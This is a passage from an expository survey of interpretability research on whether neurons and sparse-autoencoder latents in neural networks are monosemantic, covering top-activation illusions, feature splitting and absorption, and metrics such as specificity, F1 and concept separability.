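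To find out how common this was, they used four datasets totaling 624,712 sentences. They collected the ten sentences that most strongly activated each of 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions, which are random weighted sums of the 768 numbers. For comparison, they drew 29 sets of ten sentences at random. Two people looked for a shared pattern in each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random.

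| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both people found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random choice | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average across the four datasets. More worryingly, the top sentences for random directions shared a pattern just as often as those for neurons. Ten top sentences that share a pattern are therefore weak evidence that a unit tracks anything.

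Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT places similar sentences close together. The sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be near one another, and so alike. Each dataset also fills its own region of the space, so the furthest sentences change with the dataset. Human judgement added to the problem, since one annotator reported 1.6 patterns per set and another 0.56.

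If this account is right, neuron 221 may not represent songs, dates or pockets, or have any simple meaning. Some neurons do have a more stable relationship to the text. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether a word's frequency rises or falls steadily as a neuron's activation increases. It did so for 23% to 30% of the pairs of neurons and words within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in every one of the four datasets, which is still more than expected by chance.

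Pooling the datasets would help only partly. In 38% of the comparisons between two datasets, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped. In the rest, all ten top sentences from one dataset had higher activations than any from the other, so the top of a pooled list would have shown only one of the two patterns.

*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives two reasons why its results may not be affected by the illusion. It studies neurons that promote one particular next token, and these neurons may behave more consistently than others. Its text also comes from The Pile, a mixture of many kinds of writing, and the top prompts in each set come from at least two parts of that mixture. But it acknowledges that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations on only one kind of text.

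### Below the highest activations

Even when the text is varied, a neuron's top-activating passages can be misleading. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 10 on words about chess and 2 on words about rain. If a million tokens include 100 chess words and 1,000 rain words, the neuron's top 100 passages will all be about chess, even though 91% of its activations are on rain words.

Bricken and colleagues found that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic to someone who reads only their top examples. To avoid this, they divided each unit's range of activations into 11 equal intervals and sampled from all of them. One of the researchers then scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and latents, without knowing which were which. A score above 8 meant that the unit seemed quite interpretable, and a score of 0 meant that the researcher could not guess what it tracked. The median score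 was 0 for neurons and 12 for latents.

Latents are cleaner than neurons, but their weak activations are also more mixed than their strong ones. Specificity is the share of a unit's firings on which the concept is present. For the Arabic-script latent, it was 81% overall, 98% when the activation was above 5, and only 25% when the latent was barely active. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so it was still about 190 times as common among the weakest firings as in the training data overall.

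The other 75% of those weak firings could mean that the latent is slightly polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues also suggest that low activations may be inconsistent because a latent's direction is at a slight angle to the feature it should capture, which would be a fault in the autoencoder. Weak firings have less effect on the output, at least in the one-layer model they studied, and most of this latent's total activation came from Arabic script. An explanation that mentions only Arabic script is therefore accurate for strong activations and much less accurate for weak ones.

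### A matter of degree

Very few neurons would count as monosemantic if the criterion allowed no exceptions. In *Measuring Monosemanticity via Causal Scrubbing*, Huang looked for monosemantic neurons in GPT-2 small and found that even the best candidates occasionally fired on tokens unrelated to their apparent concept. Huang also points out that people who check neurons by hand see only a small fraction of the model's 50,257 possible tokens. Rare exceptions are easy to miss. If a second concept accounts for 1% of a neuron's firings, someone who reads 20 random firings has an 82% chance of missing that concept, and would need to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

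Huang concludes that it is more useful to ask how monosemantic a neuron is than whether it is monosemantic. Some existing usage allows for degrees. In one test Huang describes, a neuron passes if a person can attribute 80% of its firings to a single concept. *Curve Detectors*, an article about neurons in an image network, reserves "polysemantic" for neurons that respond about equally to different kinds of input. The neurons it describes respond strongly to curves and weakly to small lines at right angles to the curve, so they do not count as polysemantic.

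Huang tried to measure the degree of monosemanticity with ten neurons whose activations most closely matched the occurrence of prepositions. The method replaces the text that a neuron receives while the rest of the model keeps the original. Where the original has a preposition, the neuron gets another text with a preposition in the same place, and elsewhere it gets a text without one. If the neuron only distinguishes prepositions from other words, the replacement should not change the model's predictions. For all ten neurons, the predicted probabilities changed less than with random replacements. But measured by the model's loss, two of the ten did worse than with random replacements. The sample was also too small to show that the effect grows with the degree of monosemanticity.

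A neuron's degree of monosemanticity also depends on what we count. The chess-and-rain neuron is 100% about chess if we go by its top 100 passages, 9% if we count all of its firings, and 33% if we add up its activations. No one figure is right for every purpose. The first describes what the neuron's strongest activations mean, and the second describes what a typical firing means. The third is the best guide to the neuron's total effect, if that effect is proportional to activation.

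A percentage also doesn't show what the remaining firings are. If 80% of a latent's firings are on recipes, the other 20% may be scattered errors or responses to a second concept. "Recipes" is a good rough label only if they are scattered errors.

### How common polysemantic units are

A November 2026 review by Barez and colleagues still describes individual neurons as often responding strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated. The most direct recent counts come from *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which studied four layers in each of three language models. The average number of distinct concepts per neuron ranged across layers from 4.5 to 5.5 in Llama-3.1-8B, 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 2.3 to 2.4 in Qwen3-4B. These are open models from 2024 and 2025, far smaller than the leading models of late 2026.

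The counts come from a chain of language-model agents. The first reads a neuron's top passages and lists every plausible trigger. Others split the list into single conditions and group those with similar meanings, and the number of groups is the count. This procedure could overstate polysemanticity, because distinct groups can still be related. Liu and colleagues give the example of a neuron with one group for causes and another for the use of prepositions, which may well overlap in a phrase such as "because of". The procedure could also understate polysemanticity, because concepts that produce only weak activations are left off the list. The refined explanations were only moderately accurate, with average scores between 0.39 and 0.66 on a measure of how well they matched the real activations. The counts support the claim that neurons with several triggers are normal in these models, but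 the difference between five concepts in one model and two in another may be partly due to the method.

A neuron can also fail to be monosemantic without being polysemantic. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, Huang found that most of the first 50 neurons each had activations that were either all positive or all negative across a large sample of tokens. Such a neuron doesn't respond to one concept, and a list of two or three concepts wouldn't describe it either.

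## What counts as one human concept

How many concepts a unit tracks depends on how finely concepts are divided. A latent that fires on every mention of a dog tracks one concept if we count by species and hundreds if we count by breed. Requiring the concept to be human raises a separate problem, because a unit may track a single property that people have never needed a word for.

### Dogs, breeds and mixtures

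A polysemantic unit responds to unrelated concepts. A latent that responds to dogs isn't polysemantic, even if greyhounds and terriers count as separate concepts, because the two are related. Choosing a broader concept also doesn't make a neuron that responds to cats and cars monosemantic. "Physical object" covers both, but it is a false explanation because the neuron doesn't respond to most other physical objects.

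Someone still has to judge which concepts are related. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats units as sets, and describes the splitting of a broad unit $\theta$ into narrower ones as

$$\theta \approx \theta_1 \cup \dots \cup \theta_r, \qquad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } j \neq l.$$

A broad unit can split into narrow units that together cover it and barely overlap. This description fits a dog latent that splits into breeds, but it also fits a cat-and-car latent that splits into a cat latent and a car latent. Because the description leaves out what the parts mean, it can't be used to tell whether a split refines one concept or separates a mixture.

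Always choosing the finest grain doesn't work either. An autoencoder with as many latents as training passages could give each passage its own latent. Every latent would be perfectly specific, but the list of latents would be as long as the data and would explain nothing.

### Six parts or nine combinations

Training may not choose the grain that the network itself uses. Smith's imaginary network stores three colours and three shapes separately, and an autoencoder can describe it with either six latents or nine. Suppose that each colour and each shape has its own direction of length 1, all at right angles, so that a red circle produces the state $d_{\text{red}} + d_{\text{circle}}$. With six latents, "red" and "circle" each fire with an activation of 1. With nine, a single "red circle" latent has the direction

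$$\frac{d_{\text{red}} + d_{\text{circle}}}{\sqrt{2}},$$

which also has length 1, and it fires with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$.

| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Latents active on a red circle | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Both versions reconstruct the state exactly, but the second term of the training loss penalises the sum of activations, so an autoencoder with room for nine latents lowers its loss by learning combinations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* to explain why larger autoencoders may learn composite latents. The number of possible composites grows quickly, since three attributes with ten values each have 30 parts but 1,000 combinations.

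The "red circle" latent is monosemantic but not atomic, because it combines simpler parts. To find out whether an output depended on redness, a researcher would have to notice that three different latents have red in common.

*Tree SAE* (2026) looks for composition by finding the other decoder direction most similar to each latent's own, then averaging these similarities. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. In the example, it is 0 for "red" and "circle" and 0.5 for "red circle" and "red square". A high average suggests that several latents carry the same information, though it doesn't show which parts the network uses.

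### What larger autoencoders learn

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough autoencoder would find such a set. To test this, Leask and colleagues compared eight autoencoders for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" uses a method called stitching, which moves latents from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. If the reconstruction improves, the latent carries information that the smaller autoencoder lacked. If it gets worse, the smaller autoencoder already had that information and the added latent duplicates it. Testing every combination would take too long, so the paper uses the similarity of decoder directions as a guide to which latents are new.

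Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest autoencoder, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them fires on "make sure". When it was active, the larger autoencoder's error was 0.29 higher than on other inputs, while the smaller one's was 0.59 higher. So the smaller autoencoder was missing information, not just representing it more coarsely.

Other latents in the larger autoencoders were finer versions of existing ones. In an earlier example from Bricken and colleagues, a latent for base64, a way of encoding data as text, split into separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. But some resembled several latents in the smaller autoencoder, as "blue square" would resemble both "blue" and "square".

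Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024), in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, tried to decompose the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). A meta-SAE is an autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of another autoencoder instead of on a model's activations. It expresses each direction as a sum of a few "meta-latents". In the version Leask and colleagues report, 2,304 meta-latents describe 49,152 latents, with about four active per latent. The latent for Albert Einstein decomposes into meta-latents for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

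To check that such breakdowns were meaningful, they gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent from five options. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. But the meta-latents accounted for only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so these breakdowns leave out much of what the latents add to the layer.

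Meta-latents are also weaker evidence about monosemanticity than about atomicity. The "Einstein" latent breaks down into science, fame and Germany, which are facts about Einstein rather than kinds of Einstein and are equally true of Max Planck. This breakdown describes the direction the latent adds to the layer, and the latent may still fire only on Einstein. Bussmann and colleagues accept that latents are typically monosemantic, and they don't claim that meta-latents are the network's true atoms. For some purposes "Einstein" may be the more useful unit. The meta-latents for the Android operating system include one for Californian cities, which looks more like an association than part of the concept.

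Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size of autoencoder gives a canonical set, and advise researchers to try several sizes and choose the one that suits their task. They experimented on two fairly small language models and did not test very large autoencoders.

### Evidence that some latents persist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that each state of a layer is a sum of a few features from a fixed set, and that these features can be recovered from the state. They prove that if every combination of features can occur, at sufficiently varied strengths, then the set is unique in a strong sense. No other set can describe every state exactly with fewer features per input, and a smaller set must use at least twice as many features as the original on some inputs.

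They also prove that, under suitable conditions, autoencoders of increasing size recover the most common features first and keep them. They illustrate this with a person who has a tiny vocabulary and sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The person might coin the word "sidewalktree", but would then have to describe a lone tree as a "sidewalktree" with "nosidewalk". Separate words work better once trees and sidewalks sometimes appear apart.

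Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every larger autoencoder. They also tested hierarchies of prefixes, places and species. At every level of each hierarchy, recovery was best in one of the two largest sizes. Some broad features faded at medium sizes and returned at larger ones, so a dog latent that is replaced by latents for individual breeds may reappear alongside them in a larger autoencoder.

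This is good evidence that splitting is not a one-way process and that broad and narrow concepts can both have latents. But about 30% of the features did not persist, and the results depend on choosing a suitable sparsity level. The uniqueness theorem also doesn't apply to the coloured shapes, because a single object cannot be both a circle and a square, so not every combination of features occurs. The nine-latent set describes every state exactly with one latent instead of two.

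### Latents with gaps and latents with duplicates

Splitting is sometimes harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one latent for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". A researcher can easily recognise both and use them together.

They also found a more troublesome kind of split, which they call feature absorption. One latent in an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B seems to fire on tokens that start with S, but it doesn't fire on "short". Another latent fires on variants of "short". The model can still spell the word, so it must get the information about its first letter from somewhere.

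Chanin and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the letter S from the layer's activations. The "short" latent's decoder direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the main S latent's was. But the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Setting it to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than zeroing any other latent did. When they removed the S direction from the latent beforehand, that effect became insignificant, so for this word the "short" latent was supplying the S information that the main S latent normally supplies.

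As with the red circle, this happens because it reduces the number of active latents. "Short" always starts with S, so a single latent can write both directions while the broader latent stays off. Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial features and an autoencoder with four latents. When the features occurred independently, each got its own latent. When feature 1 could occur only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 learned to fire on feature 0 except when feature 1 was present. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders.

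It is simpler to describe the S latent as tracking an ordinary concept with gaps than to define a new concept that fits it exactly. The latent may fire only on tokens that start with S, in which case its specificity is perfect, but it doesn't fire on all of them. An exact explanation would have to list the exceptions, such as "short", which have nothing obvious in common. If a concept could be defined to exclude them, almost any set of inputs would count as a concept. The explanation "fires only on tokens that start with S" can still be true, but it doesn't imply that a token starts with another letter whenever the latent is inactive.

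Duplicate latents cause a different problem. Zhang and Wang call it feature sharding when latents write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. Their main example is a latent for "the" and one for possessives such as "whose", which seldom fired together but had similar effects on the output. Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoder directions only 0.21. In the intervention test, one latent raised the score of "aim" in 15 of 18 prompts and the other in 16.

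Zhang and Wang treat this as one concept divided among several latents, and the similar effects support their view. But grammarians class both "the" and "whose" as determiners, and both usually come before a noun. The two latents are therefore fragments of one concept if "determiner" counts as the concept. If concepts are defined more narrowly, each latent has its own, and the shared direction may only reflect what those concepts have in common. Both descriptions predict similar effects, so the intervention results can't be used to choose between them.

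The pattern seems fairly common. On average, 21.5% of latent pairs with similar decoder directions fired at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one latent fired mostly at positions where the other also fired, as it would if it represented a narrower concept and the other a broader one.

### Fixing the grain in advance

One reply is to choose the level of detail before judging the unit. Zhang and Wang define monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts fixed at a stated level of detail. In *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, the question is similarly whether splitting a unit further would improve the explanation at the chosen level.

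Whether a dog latent counts as one concept depends on the question being asked, as it does for the neuron that responds to dog heads facing either way. Dividing the latent into breeds may not help explain how a model recognises texts about animals, but it may help explain why the model predicts racing vocabulary after "greyhound". The cat-and-car neuron has a weaker claim to representing one concept, because separating cats from cars would improve the answer to almost any question about what the neuron contributes.

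This reply makes disagreements easier to settle if researchers decide how fine-grained concepts should be before seeing the inputs. Otherwise, they can define a concept to fit the inputs, such as "starts with S, except for 'short'".

Even detecting a split requires deciding how much improvement is enough. Chanin and colleagues count a split when adding another latent raises the score for recognising a first letter by more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. They chose this threshold after looking at examples, in which real splits raised the score by 0.05 to 0.1. With a higher threshold, they would count fewer splits in the same autoencoder.

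Researchers can also represent concepts at several levels of detail at once. *Digging Deeper* (2026) uses a hierarchical autoencoder whose top level might have a unit for apples, with a unit for red apples beneath it. Researchers then don't have to choose between the two concepts, and the hierarchy records how they are related. They still have to decide how many levels to include and find out whether the network itself uses that hierarchy.

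### Looking for stable units

A different reply is to let the network's own structure decide. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* proposes stability as a test, by which it means that different units, and different combinations of them, remain distinguishable. Let $K$ be the largest number of units active on any input and $\mu$ the largest overlap between two unit directions. If

$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K - 1},$$

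then no two combinations of at most $K$ units from the set produce the same state. With five active units, for example, every overlap has to be below 1/9. Real sets seldom satisfy this for every input and every pair of units. The stability score, from 0 to 1, therefore measures how far up the ranges of overlap and activity the condition still holds.

The paper treats distinguishability as necessary but not sufficient for monosemanticity, and measures how the two are related. For each layer or stage of a model, the researchers sampled ten units and up to ten inputs that activated each one. A unit's monosemanticity score was the share of those inputs that a common concept could explain. A language model assigned the scores for text, with manual checks, and people assigned them for images.

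The overall correlation between stability and monosemanticity was 0.71, and within individual settings it ranged from 0.37 to 0.93. This supports the claim that autoencoders with more distinguishable units also tend to have more monosemantic ones. The stability score cannot be used to test a single unit, because it describes the whole set of units.

Stability doesn't fix the grain either. In the coloured-shape example, the six separate directions have no overlap, so they easily meet the limit of 1/3 for two active units. Among the nine combinations, directions that share a colour or a shape have an overlap of 0.5, but only one unit is active at a time, so the limit is 1. Both sets pass. (The paper adjusts its measure of overlap to the set of units, but the nine combinations pass on that measure too.)

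Stable units also don't usually match human categories. In the paper's comparison with sememes, a single unit recovered a sememe almost completely in only about 1% of cases, and most sememes each took more than six units to recover.

"Stable" can also mean that a unit reappears when researchers retrain the autoencoder. The research group EleutherAI notes that learned features can be "somewhat arbitrary", because different patterns of absorption may give similar losses. It also cites earlier work finding that ReLU autoencoders were quite stable across random starting points. When Peng and colleagues varied the training data instead, pairs of autoencoders shared 26% to 59% of their features. With principal component analysis, a standard alternative, pairs mostly shared none and never more than 15%.

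Reappearance across training runs is a more useful test of an individual latent, since a latent that reappears is unlikely to be an accident of one run. But it may reappear because the same shortcut always lowers the loss. If absorbing "starts with S" into the "short" latent lowers the loss every time, the S latent could fail to fire on "short" in every run.

### One property that nobody has named

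A unit can track one thing even when the inputs that make it fire look unrelated. Suppose a network takes a starting number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. A unit that fired when this took exactly 7 steps would fire only for the starting numbers 3, 20, 21 and 128.

Someone who saw only those numbers would probably call the unit polysemantic, but someone who knew the procedure could explain it exactly as "the number takes seven steps to reach 1". The inputs do share a property, since the starting number determines the count, but it is hard to describe without mentioning the procedure. People already have the words for this property but lack a way to recognise it from the inputs.

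In other cases, people have no word for the concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, and propose coining new words for machine concepts. Their best example comes from chess, where researchers extracted unfamiliar concepts from AlphaZero and taught them to four top grandmasters. This shows that people can learn concepts that have no established names, but it doesn't show that AlphaZero has a single unit for each concept.

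Hewitt and colleagues also warn against using a familiar word too readily. In 2017 OpenAI found a neuron that tracked reasonably well whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a sentiment neuron. A new label would remind researchers that the neuron's version of sentiment probably differs from ours. The warning applies to any explanation that uses an ordinary word for a unit, because the word may fit most of the top passages and still include or exclude the wrong cases.

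Words offer a rough guide to how broad or narrow a human concept should be. A successful word is general enough to use in many situations and specific enough to be informative. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would hardly ever be useful, while "thing" conveys almost nothing. This explains why people have settled on words like "dog" and "greyhound", but it doesn't show that a network divides its inputs in the same way.

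Hewitt and colleagues argue for new vocabulary. They concede that existing words may be enough to describe any concept, but argue that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine, whereas a single word like "house" easily forms "houseboat". This is a convincing reason to coin words, but it is less relevant to correctness, because a long description of a unit can be just as true as a short one.

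### Concepts and vocabularies

Differences between human languages raise the same problem. Hewitt and colleagues mention the Dutch word *gezelligheid*, a sense of warmth and cosiness that sometimes includes friendship. If a unit tracked *gezelligheid*, a researcher working in English might list warmth, cosiness and friendship and conclude that the unit was polysemantic, while a Dutch speaker would name one concept. Similarly, English has one word for a garden gate and a gate across a driveway, but a unit that responds to both might look polysemantic to speakers of a language with separate words for them.

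If a unit counted as monosemantic only when a single word described what it responds to, the same unit could be monosemantic in one language and polysemantic in another. Some apparently polysemantic units may respond to a single idea that English needs several words to express. It would be better to call these units compositional and keep "polysemantic" for units whose inputs have nothing relevant in common.

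But this argument doesn't remove the distinction. A Dutch speaker can explain to an English speaker what the examples of *gezelligheid* share, and anyone can see what the two kinds of gate share. Nobody has found a comparable shared feature for cat faces and the fronts of cars. A language could have one word for both, but the word would be ambiguous, like "bank". A single word is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a single concept.

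Vocabularies are also not arbitrary. Peng and colleagues point to Swadesh lists, linguists' collections of concepts that have words in essentially all languages, such as "knee", "river", "red" and "to drink". They suggest that efficient descriptions of the world tend to converge on certain concepts. But the lists cover only basic vocabulary, so they don't help much in deciding whether a network should have a unit for dogs, for greyhounds or for both.

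### Nameable or merely coherent

Researchers differ on whether a concept has to be expressible in words. *Position* (2025), a paper on using sparse autoencoders to discover unknowns, defines concepts in practice through natural-language descriptions. Zhang and Wang require units that people can interpret, and test them by having a language model rank passages using only a written explanation of the unit, so a unit can't do well until someone has described it. Barez and colleagues require only that a concept be a distinct unit of information that recurs across contexts.

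*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) is closer to that second view. It samples 1,000 latents and has a judge examine ten strong activations of each. A latent passes if one coherent meaning or function best explains at least six of them and no surface pattern alone is enough to explain them. The judge cannot count general similarity of topic or a shared source document. But the judge must write down the concept, so a coherent property can pass only if the judge can put it into words.

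The test also excludes some properties that are easy to name, such as punctuation, fixed phrases and named entities, which it classes as surface patterns. A latent that fired only on the name "Einstein" would fail, even though most researchers would call it monosemantic. Whether a unit passes depends on what the test counts as a concept, as well as on how consistently the unit responds.

Coherence is the better requirement for the unit itself. If monosemanticity required a name, the high-low frequency detectors in image networks would have become monosemantic when researchers coined one, without any change in the network. Requiring only coherence avoids this, but then a unit can be monosemantic before anyone can write a correct explanation of it.

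## Scoring a unit against labelled concepts

If researchers know which concepts each input contains, they can check how many concepts a unit responds to. In artificial data they know the concepts for certain because they generate them themselves. For real text they need labels, which come from human annotators or from a rule that a computer can apply.

### The ratio for toy models

Jermyn and colleagues trained small networks on artificial data with 512 features. They squeezed the features into 64 numbers, and in one task the network had to recover the original strengths. To score a neuron, they switched on one feature at a time, at strength 1, and recorded the neuron's response. If $h_j$ is its activation when only feature $j$ is present, and $h_j^{+}$ is the same number with negative values set to zero, the score is

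$$r = \frac{\max(h_1, \dots, h_{512})}{\delta + h_1^{+} + \dots + h_{512}^{+}}.$$

This is the neuron's strongest response to any feature, divided by the sum of its responses to all of them. The tiny constant $\delta$ prevents division by zero when a neuron never fires. Setting negative values to zero matters only for nonlinear functions that can produce them. The score is 1 for a neuron that responds to a single feature and about 0.002 for one that responds equally to all 512.

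Jermyn and colleagues called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999, a threshold they described as arbitrary. In their most monosemantic network with 1,024 neurons, 503 features had exactly one such neuron and five had two. The other four features had neurons that scored between 0.9 and 0.999. Networks trained at lower learning rates reached the same loss with far fewer monosemantic neurons.

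A middling ratio is hard to interpret. A neuron with a response of 1 to dogs and 0.5 to tax law scores 0.67, while one with a response of 1 to dogs and 0.001 to each of the other 511 features scores 0.66, although it is a dog detector with faint noise. The ratio also ignores how common each feature is. The imaginary neuron with an activation of 10 on chess and 2 on rain would score 0.83, even though 91% of its firings were on rain. Because the test presents features one at a time, a neuron that fires only when a red light and a high tone occur together scores 0, although a single description covers all its firings.

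### Comparing latents with known features

Later work on artificial data often compares directions instead of activations. Mencattini and colleagues square the cosine similarity between each latent's direction and each true concept's direction, and keep the largest square for each latent. If $s_i$ is the result for latent $i$, the polysemanticity of a set of $m$ latents is

$$P = \frac{(1 - s_1) + \dots + (1 - s_m)}{m}.$$

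A latent that points exactly along one concept adds 0 to the sum. The "red circle" latent, which lies at 45 degrees to both "red" and "circle", adds 0.5. A latent at right angles to every true concept adds 1, so a high score can come from latents that match no true concept as well as from latents that mix concepts.

Researchers need to compare units with labelled concepts even when reconstruction is good. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, in which the autoencoders had the right number of latents and the right level of sparsity. Three types of autoencoder explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. A fourth recovered nearly all of them in one version of the test.

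Tests on artificial data have also become more realistic. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built large artificial datasets in which features overlap, occur together and form hierarchies. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses their model with 16,384 features and explains two of its scores. For one, researchers pair latents with true features, using each at most once, and average the cosine similarities of the pairs. For the other, they match each latent to the feature it correlates with best and compare when the two are active. This second score is the F1 score, which combines specificity and sensitivity:

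$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity}}.$$

F1 is a sensible measure of how well a latent detects a feature, but a low value doesn't imply that the latent is polysemantic. A latent that fires only on one feature but misses half of its occurrences has an F1 of 0.67.

### The Arabic-script test

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real language model. Bricken and colleagues therefore chose concepts that a simple rule can recognise. Arabic script is one, because Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, keeps each script in its own blocks. They gave each string $s$ the score

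$$\log \frac{P(s \mid \text{Arabic script})}{P(s)},$$

which is positive if the string is more likely in Arabic script than in the training text as a whole.

Bricken and colleagues measured specificity as the share of the latent's firings that were on Arabic script, which was the 81% mentioned earlier. For sensitivity, they looked for Arabic text that the latent missed. In a random sample, it failed to fire on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". A different latent for Arabic script fired in exactly those places. The model also splits some Arabic characters into two tokens, and the main latent fires only on the second, while another latent fires on the first. These gaps don't make the latent polysemantic, and Bricken and colleagues consider specificity more important than sensitivity for ruling out polysemanticity.

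They also calculated the correlation between the latent's activation and the rule's verdict over 40 million tokens, which was 0.74. A correlation reflects specificity and sensitivity together. For a rare concept and a unit that is simply on or off, it is roughly

$$\sqrt{\text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}.$$

Such a unit could reach 0.74 with a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 55%, or the other way round. In the first case it fires on only part of one concept, and in the second almost half of its firings are on something else.

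Some of the disagreement between a latent and a rule may come from errors in the rule. A latent for DNA sequences correlated at 0.8 with a rule that looked for strings of the letters A, T, C and G. The latent also fired on sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing letters, which the rule missed. Bricken and colleagues also say that they cherry-picked the latents for this test, because most concepts, such as text about fantasy games, have no simple rule. The test therefore shows that some latents are highly specific, but not how many.

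A researcher can also raise a unit's specificity by choosing a broader label. The cat-and-car neuron would have a much higher specificity for "physical object" than for "cat". Oikarinen and colleagues tested many scores for this weakness by adding wrong labels or removing right ones and checking whether the score fell, as it should. In the final layer of a scene-classification network, specificity (which they call recall) never fell when they added wrong labels, and sensitivity (their precision) fell in only 48% of cases when they removed right ones. Correlation fell in over 99% of cases in both tests. Accuracy never fell when they removed right labels, and it is also a poor score for rare concepts. Only 0.13% of tokens are in Arabic script, so a latent that never fired would be 99.87% accurate at detecting it.

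Correlation is a good way to check whether an explanation fits a unit, but specificity is more useful for checking whether the unit is monosemantic, as long as the label names a single concept that is neither too broad nor too narrow.

### Average activation and shared neurons

With more than two labels, a researcher can compare a unit's responses across all of them. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) does this with a class selectivity index,

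$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on its best class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all the others. The index is 1 if the unit fires on only one class and 0 if its average is the same for every class. The paper acknowledges that a unit carrying a little information about every class would score low.

A high index can be even more misleading. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) reports a unit in AlexNet, an image classifier, with an index of 0.94, but only 11% of the 100 images that activated it most belonged to its best class. This can happen because the index compares averages. With 1,000 classes of 50 images each, for example, a unit might have an activation of 10 on every lemon, 15 on a random 2% of the other images, and 0 on the rest. Its average would be 10 for lemons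 and 0.3 for everything else, giving an index of 0.94. But 999 other images would activate it more strongly than any lemon.

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) listed the 80 neurons with the highest average activation for each concept in a dataset. They measured the overlap between the lists by dividing the number of neurons on every list by the number on at least one. For four parts of speech, the overlap was about 38% in the language model Gemma 2 2B and about 18% in a sparse autoencoder with roughly 16,000 latents. It was lower still in an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents.

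The result depends heavily on the choice of labels. A latent for football would fire on nouns, verbs and adjectives in a match report, so if the labels were parts of speech, it could appear on several of the lists despite tracking only one concept. If the labels were topics, it would appear on only one.

### Concept separability

Two concepts can also share a neuron but produce different activations. Fereidouni and colleagues therefore compare the whole distribution of a unit's activations for each concept. Let $f_i$ be that distribution for concept $i$ out of $k$, let $M$ be the average of the $k$ distributions, and let $H$ be entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The unit's score is

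$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(f_i)}{\log_2 k}}.$$

The numerator is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero if the distributions are identical and $\log_2 k$ if none of them overlap, so $D$ runs from 0 to 1. Suppose someone picks a concept at random, takes an input with that concept, and tells you only the unit's activation. Then $D^2$ is the share of your uncertainty about the concept that the activation removes.

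They averaged $D$ over all the units in a layer:

| Dataset | Gemma 2 2B | Autoencoder, about 16,000 latents | Autoencoder, about 65,000 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| DBpedia (14 classes of encyclopedia entry) | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Types of named entity | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

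On DBpedia, a unit with the base model's average score would remove 16% of the uncertainty about the class, and a unit with the larger autoencoder's average would remove 46%. Latents are clearly better than neurons on this measure.

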